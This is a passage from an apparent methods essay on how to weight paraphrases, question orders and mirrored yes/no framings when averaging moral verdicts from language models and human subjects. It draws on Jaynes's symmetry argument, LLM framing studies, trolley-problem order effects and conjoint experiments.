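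The principle does no better with chords, according to Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*. They raise three difficulties:

- There are infinitely many probability distributions over chords, and for many of them nobody can calculate the entropy exactly. We may therefore be unable to find out which distribution has the most.
- The entropy of a continuous distribution has no upper limit, so infinitely many distributions tie for the maximum. If they disagree about the longer chord, Bertrand's paradox is back. If they agree, Shackel and Rowbottom argue, the probability must be 1/2, because any distribution that favours longer chords has a counterpart that favours the rest. But the same reasoning gives 1/2 to chords under half the side's length, and 1/2 to those between half and the full length. These two groups make up all the chords that are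 not longer, so their probabilities should sum to 1/2, and they sum to 1.
- Excluding distributions with unlimited entropy leaves at least two even distributions, which tie for the maximum and give different answers.

They regard the second difficulty as conclusive. Some defenders of maximum entropy, such as Jon Williamson, accept that it may not give a unique answer. That may be acceptable in a theory of rational belief, but it leaves the analyst with several averages.

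### How much the mix of rewordings matters

The choice of paraphrases matters if different types of rewording have different effects, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva provide the most detailed evidence that they do. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword each of their 2,939 forum posts in 11 ways. Three were surface edits, two changed the viewpoint and six added a persuasive remark. Two reviewers checked 100 of the results and judged that all preserved the central conflict, though one reviewer saw unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

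GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged who was at fault. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or that there was too little information. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the most common of three verdicts on the original post.

| Type of rewording | Example | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Add a sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
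| Persuasion | Add "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Viewpoint, first person | Remove the forum's slang and ask "Am I at fault?" | 21.3% |
| Viewpoint, third person | Call the narrator "the main person" | 27.3% |

The two viewpoint changes together flipped 24.3% of verdicts. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts withstood surface edits but flipped when the viewpoint changed.

Surface edits probably have a small effect beyond the models' run-to-run noise. Across three runs on unedited posts, the models gave inconsistent verdicts 8.3% of the time on average, which is close to the figure for surface edits. But three runs have more chances to disagree than one new run has to differ from their majority. If a model's verdicts vary between two options, the new run differs from the majority between a third and two thirds as often as the three runs disagree, so the comparable noise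 is about 3% to 6%.

Changing the viewpoint has a much larger effect than the noise, but the effect may not be due to wording alone. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that retelling a story can subtly change how it portrays people's intentions or their distance from one another, which may be morally relevant. The retold versions also used different answer labels, because the forum's slang no longer fitted. The persuasive remarks often add information, such as what the narrator's friends think, so many of the versions with these remarks are not framings of the same facts.

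Across all 11 rewordings (six persuasive, three surface and two viewpoint), 12.4% of verdicts flipped. If each type kept the same flip rate, a set of nine surface rewordings and one viewpoint rewording would average 9.2%, while one surface and nine viewpoint rewordings would average 22.6%. A researcher could therefore report that models are fairly stable or quite unstable, depending on which type the generator produced more often.

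The mix of paraphrases can also decide the verdict on a single case. Suppose a model blames the narrator 60% of the time under surface edits and 30% of the time under changed viewpoints. With nine surface edits and one viewpoint change, the average is 57%, so the narrator is judged at fault. With three surface edits and two viewpoint changes, as in the study, the average is 48% and the verdict reverses. The average falls below 50% whenever surface edits make up less than two thirds of the set.

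Averages over many posts are less sensitive, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that surface edits flipped verdicts about equally in both directions. Changing the viewpoint shifted verdicts more systematically, away from blaming one party and towards blaming everyone or no one.

How the models were asked for a verdict also mattered. In the main experiment, they gave a verdict and then explained it. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system message, where developers put standing instructions for a model, changed 22.5% on average, but 39% for GPT-4.1 and 11% for Claude. Giving the post with no instructions changed 55%. In that condition, the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% of replies contained no verdict.

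Some of these figures may be too high. Another model sorted the free replies into verdicts. In a sample that humans also checked, it found no verdict in 40% of replies, compared with 15% to 19% for the human raters. The posts were also selected in equal numbers from four verdict categories, whereas in the full collection more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. The figures are therefore not directly comparable with the 7.5% and 24.3% for surface and viewpoint changes. They still show that averaging over 11 rewordings leaves out a large source of variation if the question always comes in the same format.

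*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports a similar contrast outside moral judgment. The study asked Llama-3.3-70B which of two countries it preferred, in settings such as a news article or a school essay. Paraphrasing the request shifted the answers far less than changing the setting did. A set of only paraphrases would make the model's preferences look more stable than they are.

### Ways to repair equal weights

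The simplest fix is to divide the weight equally among types of wording and then equally within each type. In the disease problem, the two lives-saved wordings share half the weight, and the "die" wording gets the other half. The average returns to 0.47 no matter how many lives-saved wordings the analyst adds. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* averages in stages like this, first over repeated answers, then over the two option orders with equal weight, and later over pairs of moral concepts.

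Weighting each type equally makes the average depend on how the analyst defines the types. In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results, equal weights on the surface, persuasion and viewpoint types raise the average flip rate from 12.4% to 14.2%. Treating first-person and third-person retellings as separate types raises it to 16.7%, because splitting a category gives it more weight, as with Keynes's countries.

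The most visible types of variation may also be the wrong way to divide a set of paraphrases. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested whether any of its six kinds of variation explained how much different models agreed in their scores. None explained it better than a random grouping of the prompts. That test concerned agreement between models rather than moral verdicts, but it is a reason to check that a division into types captures differences that affect the answers.

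Another repair is to remove near-duplicates, which requires a measure of similarity and a cutoff. The word-overlap measure that Faghih and colleagues used works badly for moral framings. "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store" overlap by 100%, because every word of the shorter sentence appears in the longer one. A filter would remove one, although Elkins and Chun found that such pairs can produce very different verdicts. "200 people will be saved" and "200 lives would be spared" overlap by only 40%, so both would stay.

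Even with a good measure of similarity, the result can depend on the order in which the analyst removes duplicates. Suppose wording B is close enough to both A and C to count as a duplicate of each, but A and C are not close enough to count as duplicates of each other. An analyst who starts by keeping B removes both A and C, while one who starts by keeping A removes only B. If the list also includes one unrelated wording, D, the wordings left from A, B and C together get half the weight in the first case and two thirds in the second.

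An analyst can give similar wordings less weight instead of removing them. Procaccia and colleagues do this for the answers used to train language models, and prove that near-copies then have little effect on the result. A simple version for framings weights each wording in proportion to 1 divided by its total similarity to every wording on the list, including itself. If "saved" and "rescued" have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to "die", each gets a quarter of the weight, and the average is 0.47.

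But most measures would also assign some similarity between "saved" and "die", since the two texts describe the same outbreak. Suppose that "saved" and "rescued" have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.6 to "die". The total similarities are then 2.5, 2.5 and 2.2. The two lives-saved wordings get 64% of the weight and the average is 0.54, so the similarity measure has reversed the verdict.

The proof by Procaccia and colleagues also assumes that people value similar answers similarly. Framing effects often break this assumption, because a small change in the text can change the verdict greatly. If an analyst instead counted wordings as similar when they produce similar verdicts, two quite different descriptions that led to the same verdict would count as copies, and their agreement would carry no extra weight.

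### The case for equal weights

Equal weights have practical advantages. Anyone who has the list of paraphrases knows every weight, and setting the weights requires no survey of how people speak and no similarity measure. Equal weights are also easy to apply to large sets. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a statistical method that estimates a model's performance across 100 prompt templates with about as much computation as testing two. The method counts every template equally and takes the pool of templates as given.

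The method estimates the spread of performance, including the median and the extremes, but these estimates also depend on which prompts are in the pool. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the lowest 5% of scores could represent what a user with no skill in writing prompts would get, but this is true only if the pool resembles the prompts that such users write.

Equal weights are also hard to tune in secret. An analyst who can choose any weights for 20 wordings has 19 numbers to adjust after seeing the answers, and could plausibly justify many of the results. With equal weights, the analyst can influence the average only by changing the list of wordings, which readers can inspect for near-copies and missing types. This protection is much stronger if the analyst fixes the list, and the rule for discarding failed paraphrases, before collecting any verdicts. Publishing the verdict for each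 wording also lets readers who object to the mix recalculate the average with their own weights.

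## Does symmetry settle the weights for order and for opposite wordings?

Orders are easier to weight than wordings because the possible orders form a complete list. Three options have six orders, and n options have n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Nobody can add a seventh order of three options or a near-copy of one of the six, so duplicates do not distort equal weights on orders as they do on paraphrases.

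Equal weights are also the only ones that satisfy symmetry. Suppose an analyst gives 60% of the weight to the order A, B and 40% to the order B, A. If someone swaps the labels of the two options, the same rule favours the other order, and the verdict may change although the question has not. With n options, some rearrangement, or *permutation*, turns any given order into any other. If no permutation may change the weights, each of the n! orders must have weight 1/n!.

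The full list of orders soon becomes too long to use, since five items have 120 orders. Researchers can instead rotate the items. The orders ABC, BCA and CAB put each item once in each position, so weighting them equally cancels a general preference for the first position. But B comes directly after A in two of these orders, and A never comes directly after B. If seeing A changes the answer about B, rotation does not balance that influence.

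### Jaynes's argument

This reasoning is a special case of a method that Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, proposed to rescue the principle of indifference from puzzles such as Bertrand's chords. He applied the principle to whole problems rather than to events, because he thought it dangerous to rely on intuition about which events are equally likely. If the statement of a problem leaves some circumstance open, changing that circumstance produces another problem about which we know exactly as much, so we must assign the same probabilities in both. Any definite solution must therefore stay the same under every such change. Jaynes called the set of changes a *transformation group*, where "group" means that the changes can be combined and undone.

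One of his examples is poker. The usual calculations do not specify the order of the deck before the shuffle, so their results must stay the same under all 52! permutations of the cards. This gives every deal the familiar equal chance.

The argument proves only that if some deals occurred more often than others, the chance of a hand would depend on the deck's starting order, and we would say that the dealer had not shuffled properly. It does not prove that every deal will occur equally often. Similarly, equal weights on orders keep the averaged verdict from depending on which option someone happened to list first, but they don't predict how often real questions use each order.

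Free paraphrase has no comparable structure. Swapping two options is a definite operation, and repeating it restores the original. An instruction such as "Put this in plainer words" has many possible results, and no rule leads from each of them back to the starting text. For any finite list of paraphrases, only equal weights stay the same under every permutation, but this is a symmetry of the list, which changes whenever someone adds a paraphrase.

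We can't require the weights to stay the same under every rewriting that preserves the meaning, because an infinite list can't have equal weights. Jaynes suspected a similar difficulty in a puzzle about how likely a mixture of water and wine is to be at least three-quarters wine, given that it is at least half wine. If all proportions of wine are equally likely, the answer is 1/2, but if all ratios of water to wine are equally likely, it is 1/3. People usually say that the puzzle gives too little information. Jaynes suggested that it may be more useful to say that it leaves so much open that no distribution can satisfy all the resulting symmetries.

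### Mirrored pairs

Some changes of wording do resemble a swap. A *mirrored pair* is two framings that differ in one reversible feature, such as which option comes first or whether the question says "approve" or "oppose". Reversing the feature twice restores the original, and the only weights that the reversal leaves unchanged are one half each. Two reversible features give four framings, each with a weight of one quarter. This works only if the set includes every combination. If an analyst asks "approve" with "yes" first and with "no" first, but asks "oppose" in only one order, equal weights on the three questions give "approve" two thirds of the total weight.

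The answers must point in the same direction before anyone averages them. "Yes" to "Do you approve?" and "no" to "Do you oppose?" both count as endorsement. Let p₊ be the endorsement rate when "yes" means endorsement, and p₋ the rate when "no" does. Huang defines

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z estimates the stance, and b measures the pull of the response feature, in this case towards "yes". A model that endorses the option under both wordings has z = 1 and b = 0. A model that says "yes" to everything has z = 0 and b = 1. If the "approve" question has weight w, the averaged verdict is

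V(w) = 1/2 + z/2 + (w − 1/2)b

With equal weights the last term disappears. Any other weights let part of the pull into the verdict.

Removing b is useful only if z then falls on the correct side of zero. Huang models the two rates as

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number θ is the underlying stance, positive if the model favours the option. The response feature shifts the stance up by m in one framing and down by m in the other. A small s means that the answers switch abruptly from "no" to "yes" near the tie, and a large s means that they change gradually.

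The logistic function satisfies σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), so

z = σ((θ + m)/s) − σ((m − θ)/s)

Since σ is strictly increasing, z is positive exactly when θ + m > m − θ, or θ > 0. So with equal weights, the average is on the correct side of one half, however strong the pull.

With θ = 0.2, m = 0.6 and s = 0.3, the endorsement rates are about 0.94 and 0.21. Equal weights give 0.57, which matches the positive stance. A weight of 0.7 on the framing with the lower rate gives 0.43 and reverses the verdict. The reversal ratio is about 1.5, so a modest imbalance would be enough to reverse the verdict.

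Equal weights do not preserve the strength of the stance. This model would endorse the option 66% of the time without any pull, but the pull lowers the average to 57%. If the decision threshold were 60%, the pull would reverse the verdict even with equal weights. Averaging log-odds avoids this under Huang's formula. The two log-odds are (θ + m)/s and (θ − m)/s, so their mean is θ/s, which converts back to the original 66%. Unanimous answers would still need adjusting first, because their log-odds are infinite.

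### When the two shifts are unequal

The proof assumes that the two framings shift the stance by equal amounts in opposite directions, which Huang lists among the model's assumptions. Two wordings can mirror each other without shifting the stance equally. Suppose that one wording raises a stance of 0.2 by 0.1, while its mirror image lowers it by 0.6. The rates are then 0.73 and 0.21, and their average is 0.47, so averaging leads to rejecting the option even though the model's original stance towards it is positive.

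Equal and opposite shifts are plausible when people are drawn to a position or a word regardless of what it stands for. Someone who tends to favor the first option on a list will favor A when A comes first, and B by about as much when B comes first. We have less reason to expect equal and opposite shifts from the two wordings of the disease problem, because gains and losses may affect people to different degrees.

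The two wordings may also not be true opposites. A person with no view on a policy can honestly say that they neither approve of it nor oppose it. Answering "no" to both questions gives endorsement rates of 0 and 1, which average to one half, and a strong preference for the word "no" gives the same result. Huang concedes that forced yes-or-no answers cannot fully separate neutrality from this preference. But neutrality seems rare among the models, which committed to one course of action in 97.5% of their free-text answers.

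### How strong are the pulls in language models?

Huang measured these pulls in 1.35 million trials with ten models. Each trial was a separate request, and the text of each dilemma stayed the same while the form of the question changed. Some models refused to answer two of the 20 dilemmas, both about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

In one part of the experiment, Huang crossed "approve" and "oppose" with the printed order of "yes" and "no". Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning off, had the largest imbalance. When "yes" came first, its endorsement rate was 91 percentage points lower if "yes" meant endorsement than if "no" did, because it answered "no" to nearly every question under both wordings. When "no" came first, the gap was just under 50 points. Averaging the two gaps gives a bias of 70 points towards the word "no". A further bias of 21 points towards the option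 printed last widens the gap when "no" is last and narrows it when "no" is first. These figures are somewhat uncertain, because fewer than half of the planned sets of questions produced complete, readable answers.

With equal weights on the two questions, Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the course with the better overall consequences about 43% of the time. The formula for V(w) implies that giving the "oppose" question slightly more than 60% of the weight would raise this above 50%, so the equal-weight verdict is fragile in this model.

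Balanced yes-or-no questions can also hide a pull. The word "yes" and the affirmative verdict always occur together in such questions, so b measures only their combined effect, and a value near zero does not show that neither has an effect. Huang separated them by having the models answer with neutral labels, such as A for yes and B for no in some trials and the reverse in others. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a pull of −0.03 in the yes-or-no format, indistinguishable from zero, but a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict with A and B as labels. The pull appeared with every set of labels tested, and more reasoning reduced it only to 0.22.

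Equal weights on "approve" and "oppose" still cancel this pull in the average, because an affirmative answer endorses the option under one wording and rejects it under the other. An analyst who balanced only the labels and their order, and always asked "Do you approve?", would leave the pull in place and raise Luna's average endorsement by about 21 percentage points, half of 0.42.

*Same Judgment, Different Yes*, published in October 2026, extends the method to 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages. The stories range from acceptable acts to clear violations, and each question is asked with both of two opposing terms, such as "wrong" and "right". The study first converts every answer into a statement about the same proposition, so that "yes" to "Was it wrong?" is comparable with "no" to "Was it right?". It then calculates the share of committed answers separately for each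 wording and weights the two shares equally. A wording that draws more committed answers therefore gets no extra weight, whereas it does in Jaipersaud and Creager's pooled figures.

With plain questions, all eight models leaned towards "no" in all six languages. On average, support for a proposition was 22 percentage points lower when "yes" stood for it than when "no" did. The study reports half this difference as its b, so its figures are not directly comparable with Huang's. When the models instead chose between two full statements, they favoured the statement that repeated the term in the question. Reversing the order of the statements does not remove that preference; balancing it requires also asking about the opposite term.

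Answers to negative questions can be hard to convert. An English speaker who disagrees can answer either "yes" or "no" to "Do you not agree?". A fixed rule for reading "yes" and "no" contradicted the rest of the model's sentence in 31% of replies to negative questions and 3% of replies to plain ones. Reading answers backwards turns an endorsement rate of p into 1 − p. No choice of weights corrects this, so the analyst has to read the whole sentence or avoid negative questions.

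### Which mirrored pairs belong in the set?

Symmetry fixes the weights within a pair of wordings but not the division of weight between pairs. Elkins and Chun's audits use four proposals about robbing a store, which form a plain pair and a pair that mentions saving the daughter. In the 16-model audit, the American models' endorsement averages 0.69 for the plain pair and about 0.23 for the daughter pair. Symmetry requires equal weights on "should" and "should not" within each pair, but the verdict still depends on how much weight each pair gets, and it reverses once the plain pair has about 59% of the total. Likewise, Scherrer and colleagues' six question forms consist of three templates, each with the actions in two orders. Symmetry supports equal weights for the two orders within a template, but not for the three templates.

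Huang's supplementary tests show that this choice can matter even when every pair is balanced. The main experiment changed only the verb, from "approve" to "oppose". For three model configurations, Huang also tried changing the whole question, so that one version asked about one course of action and the other asked about the alternative. The equal-weight endorsement rate rose from 38% to 49% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 43% to 52% for Sonnet 4.5, both without extended reasoning. Changes in the models probably don't explain this, because requests that were identical in both experiments gave almost the same results weeks apart. Luna's average hardly moved, but its pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1, no longer distinguishable from zero. The hidden preference may therefore depend on how a researcher reverses the question.

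### When one case influences the next

Reversing two options within a question gives the advantage of coming first to the other option. But if people judge case A and then case B, reversing the cases only removes A's influence on the answer about B, without creating an opposite influence that could cancel it.

Suppose 70% of people endorse an action when they see it first, and 40% do when they see it after another case. Weighting the two orders equally gives 55%, which is 15 points below the rate when the action comes first, so half of the 30-point shift remains. In general, if an earlier case shifts an endorsement rate by c, equal weights leave a shift of c/2. If two cases shift each other by equal amounts in opposite directions, the shifts cancel in an average over both cases, but not in the verdict on either one. If only one case influences the other, part of the shift remains even in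 the average over both.

Experiments with trolley problems have found this kind of lopsided influence. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) presented series of dilemmas in different orders. Order affected the answers when all the dilemmas were of one kind, but had no major effect in two other series with different kinds of dilemma.

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) reanalysed these results in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* and noticed an asymmetry. In the series of trolley problems, people agreed less with diverting the train by a switch if they had already judged the other cases, but their view of pushing someone off a bridge did not depend on the order. In one of the mixed series, agreement with diverting the train also fell, from 2.9 to 1.5 on a scale from −5 to 5, when that case came after two medical cases in which saving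 five people meant killing one.

Wiegmann and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 50 people, who judged five trolley cases on a scale from 1 to 6. Half of them started with the switch case and ended with the push case, and the other half went through the same series backwards. The three cases in between, called Run Over, Redirect and Trap, made the change gradual. A separate group of 100 students judged one case each. Ratings above 3.5 indicate agreement with the action:

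| Case | Judged alone | Series starting with switch | Series starting with push | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 | 3.38 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 | 3.18 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 | 3.18 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 | 2.68 |
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.16 |

With equal weights, the average rating is against diverting the train, although people agreed with diverting it both when they judged the case alone and when they judged it first. The verdicts on Run Over and Redirect reverse in the same way. Equal weights produce a tie if we count people instead of averaging ratings, because about 70% agreed with diverting the train when the case came first and about 30% when it came last. Among those who judged the case alone, 85% agreed.

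This effect is unusually strong, and the sample is small. Wiegmann and colleagues attribute the size of the effect to the gradual steps between cases. They also cite an experiment by Lanteri and colleagues that used only the two main cases. In that experiment, 94% of people found diverting the train acceptable when that case came first, and 78% did when it came after the push case, so weighting the two orders equally reduces the majority but doesn't reverse it. The two series in the table are only 2 of the 120 possible orders, and an average over all of them might show a smaller shift.

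Larger samples suggest that the influence runs in both directions, but unequally. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), diverting the train averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Pushing someone averaged 5.5 and 5.2 respectively, and dropping someone through a trapdoor averaged 4.8 and 4.3.

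The rating for diverting the train thus crossed the neutral point of 4, but the equal-weight average of 3.7 is on the same side as the first answers. Neither expertise nor a compulsory 15-second delay with instructions to consider other versions of the case reduced the effects. Researchers therefore cannot count on careful or well-trained judges to make the choice of weights unimportant.

### Using only first answers

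Using only each person's first answer removes the influence of earlier cases. For each case, this puts all the weight on the orders that begin with that case. In Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, first answers were close to the ratings from people who judged a single case (4.08 versus 4.45 for the switch case, and 2.16 versus 1.95 for the push case). First answers are the better measure if the aim is to find out how people judge a case on its own.

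If each person judges five cases and each case comes first equally often, keeping only the first answers leaves a fifth of the data and makes the sampling error roughly 2.2 times as large. Asking each person about only one case would be more efficient, but then researchers couldn't observe whether the same person treats similar cases alike.

One can also dispute whether later answers are contaminated. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, 17 also rejected diverting the train at the end of the series. Of the 17 who began by agreeing with diverting the train, 11 had switched to disagreeing by the time they reached the push. Wiegmann and colleagues speculate that rejecting the push leads people to look for a reason, such as a rule against killing an innocent person, which they then apply to the remaining cases. If so, the later answers follow from a principle, and people who hold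 that principle may regard them as more considered. The order is morally irrelevant, but it may determine whether a person thinks of a relevant principle.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a similar pattern: 24% of people rated the switch and push cases as equally bad when the switch case came first, compared with 45% when the push case came first. First answers alone would therefore make people look more inclined to distinguish between the cases than many of them are after judging both. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, found that considering the two problems together promotes consistency. Their design avoids presenting one case before the other, but it measures comparative judgment, which may differ from how people respond to either case alone.

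A researcher studying language models can avoid part of this choice by sending every case as a separate request, as Huang did. Every answer is then a first answer, and no data are lost. But each question still has to put one option first and use one of two opposing terms, so the researcher needs mirrored pairs with equal weights.

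## Should the weights follow how people actually phrase the question?

An analyst can also take the weights from the way people really talk. *Usage weighting* gives each framing a weight proportional to how often a stated population uses it. If members of that population use framing f a total of n_f times, then

w_f = n_f / Σ_g n_g

where the sum runs over every framing in the wording set. Scherrer and colleagues had something like this in mind when they called a natural p(z) hard to build.

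Usage weighting avoids the duplication problem of equal weights. Suppose 40% of speakers describe the disease problem in terms of lives saved, most using "saved" and a few using "rescued". The lives-saved wordings together get 40% of the weight whether an analyst lists the two words as one framing or two.

### Whose usage counts?

The weights depend on whose phrasings are counted. For a deployed language model, the obvious choice is its users, since it will answer their messages. A study of public opinion might use speakers of the language in general, or news writers, because many people first hear of an issue from the news. For a quarrel, one could use the parties' own words.

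These populations can differ enough to change a verdict. In the disease problem, the sure option wins if the "saved" wording has more than 56% of the weight. If health officials say "saved" 70% of the time, the sure option averages 0.57 under their usage. If reporters say it 40% of the time, it averages 0.42 under theirs. The total variation bound limits such differences, but only loosely here, because the two weightings are 30 points apart.

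Weighting by usage can also favor one side of a dispute, because that side may do most of the talking. In the forum posts that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, the narrator is one of the people in the conflict, so weighting by usage on that forum would give almost all the weight to one party's account. This matters because the models' verdicts often changed when the story was told in the third person. An analyst could give each side half the weight, as with a mirrored pair, but that would no longer be usage weighting. The other side would probably also report different facts, so the two accounts would differ in more than framing.

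### Estimating the frequencies

To estimate usage weights, an analyst collects conversation logs or published text, finds the passages that raise the case, and counts how many use each framing, such as describing the outcome as lives saved. The analyst has to count framings instead of exact sentences because exact sentences rarely recur. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) explain in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* that individually improbable sentences make up much of what people say, and that new ones keep appearing however large the sample.

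Even a very large log may contain few examples of any one case. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) started from 1.77 million messages that people had sent to language models, but after filtering and grouping by topic, each group had between 15 and 540 messages. Suppose 60 of 100 relevant messages use the "saved" wording. The standard error of that share is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 5 percentage points, so the true share could easily be below the 56% at which the verdict reverses.

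Logs also leave out some people and may heavily overrepresent others. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had access to OpenAI's own records of ChatGPT conversations, but could use only those of people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. In one public collection of a million conversations, Röttger and colleagues found 4,915 messages mentioning "hydrometry", which they removed as spam. Counting each person once would limit the influence of this repetition, but it requires knowing who sent each message.

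An analyst could take the weights from a language model, which assigns a probability to any sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words, each given the words before it. LeBrun and colleagues tested how accurate such probabilities are. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, in which they could calculate every probability exactly. They then trained other models on a million sentences from this language and compared these models' estimates with the true values.

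The models gave too little probability to new sentences from the language, and the error was worse for rarer sentences. They gave too much probability to ungrammatical sentences. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. These models were tiny by current standards, so the size of the error may not carry over to larger ones.

When the analyst scales the weights to sum to 1, a model's error cancels only if it changes every sentence's probability by the same factor, so an error that grows with rarity remains. Suppose one wording is four times as common as another. If the model halves the probability of the common wording and divides that of the rare one by ten, the ratio becomes 20 to 1, and the rare wording's weight falls from 20% to about 5%.

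The probability of one sentence also doesn't measure how often people use a framing, because thousands of different sentences may express the same framing. And developers train chat models further to give good answers, so the models' probabilities may be a poor guide to how users ask questions.

### Reweighting answers that already exist

Researchers who collected answers under one distribution of framings can still estimate the average under another. Statisticians often call the target distribution p and the distribution used for collection q, and weight each answer by the ratio p/q. Since p_f already denotes a verdict, let w_f be the target weight and q_f the share of answers collected under framing f. Each answer i under framing f then counts

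r_i = w_f / q_f

times, and the averaged verdict is

V(w) = Σ_i r_i y_i / Σ_i r_i

where y_i is 1 if the answer endorses the option and 0 otherwise. With n answers in all, framing f supplies n × q_f of them. Each counts w_f/q_f times, so together they contribute n × w_f, which is the target share. This works only if q_f is above zero wherever w_f is. No ratio can recover the verdict on a framing that nobody was shown.

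In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, about half of the 307 students read each wording. If 80% of real speakers use the "saved" wording, each answer to it should count about 1.62 times and each answer to the other wording 0.40 times. The average share choosing the certain outcome then rises from 0.47 to 0.62.

Unequal ratios make the estimate less precise, because a few answers can dominate it. The *effective sample size*, a measure due to Kish, is

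ESS = (Σ_i r_i)² / Σ_i r_i²

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision, if answers vary about as much under each framing. For the 307 students it is 224, a modest loss of precision.

The loss can be much greater. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 answers, 100 under each of ten framings, and then learns that people use one framing 91% of the time and each of the others 1%. The ratios are 9.1 for the common framing and 0.1 for the rest. The effective sample size is 1,000²/8,290, or about 121, and the sampling error is 2.9 times what 1,000 equally weighted answers would give.

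Sampling framings in proportion to usage from the start avoids this loss but leaves only about ten answers under each rare framing. Collecting equally many answers under each framing lets readers apply other weights later. The choice matters less with language models, because the researcher can usually ask each question many more times.

### A worked case: candidates for office

The closest full comparison of equal and realistic weights comes from political science. In a *conjoint experiment*, people choose between invented profiles, such as two candidates, whose attributes the researcher varies at random. Researchers estimate the effect of one attribute, such as gender, averaged over all the others, so they have to choose how to weight the profiles.

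In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai reviewed articles from political science journals between 2014 and 2018 and found that 88% made every value of every attribute equally likely. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their distribution. Equal weights can produce profiles that hardly exist in reality. Two thirds of the Republican candidates in an experiment by Ono and Burden were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with 3 of the 296 Republicans in the 115th US Congress.

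Ono and Burden had 1,583 people each judge ten pairs of candidates described by 13 attributes. With equal weights, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen by 0.09 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. De la Cuesta and colleagues then weighted the profiles to match real members of Congress. Being a woman lowered a candidate's chance by 1.98 points (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 3.54) with the attributes of real Republicans, and raised it by 5.69 points (4.13 to 7.25) with those of real Democrats. These estimates come from simulations based on a model fitted to the original answers.

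So the average was near zero because two effects in opposite directions largely cancelled out. The sign also depended on the choice of population, just as it can when officials and reporters describe an outbreak differently. Party accounted for less than a fifth of the gap between the equal-weight and Democratic estimates. The rest came from many smaller differences, such as the candidates' positions on defence.

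The choice of weights hardly changed the effect of a presidential candidate being a woman. The effect was −2.42 points with equal weights and similar with either realistic distribution, because it varied little with the candidate's other attributes. The covariance formula implies that the weights on framings also matter little when the verdict varies little between framings.

Sometimes no real distribution exists to copy. Peterson had studied how the amount voters know about the candidates affects how much they favour their own party's candidate. De la Cuesta and colleagues constructed two artificial distributions, in which voters saw each attribute other than party 20% or 80% of the time. Belonging to the voter's party gave a candidate an advantage of 61.84 points in the first and 38.39 in the second. Reporting both results is more informative than averaging over a mixture of the two distributions.

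Their method also helps when a researcher knows how common each attribute is but not how often attributes occur together. Drawing each attribute separately then gives the right average effect, provided that no combination of three or more attributes has an effect of its own. An averaged verdict needs a stronger assumption, because it can be wrong even if only a combination of two attributes has such an effect. Suppose half of all speakers ask "Do you approve?" and always put "yes" first, while the other half ask "Do you oppose?" and always put "no" first. Only two of the four possible combinations occur. If endorsement is 80% under those two and 20% under the others, the average over actual usage is 80%, but multiplying the separate frequencies weights all four combinations equally and gives 50%.

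The comparison with framings is limited because a rare wording of a moral case still describes the same case, whereas a candidate's view on abortion is a fact that voters may properly care about. An average over unrealistic candidates therefore describes choices that nobody faces.

### Realistic wordings with equal weights

Researchers can take their wordings from real usage without taking the frequencies. Röttger and colleagues did this to measure whether language models favour one side of political issues when people ask for help with writing. They searched five collections of real conversations and found about 8,700 relevant requests for writing help. Annotators replaced the topic of each suitable request with a placeholder, leaving spelling mistakes and other quirks in place. This gave 5,362 templates, of which 3,916 were unique. From the groups of messages on political topics they extracted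 212 issues, and they wrote each issue in a neutral, a positive and a negative form, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining everything with everything gave

3,916 × 212 × 3 = 2,490,576 prompts

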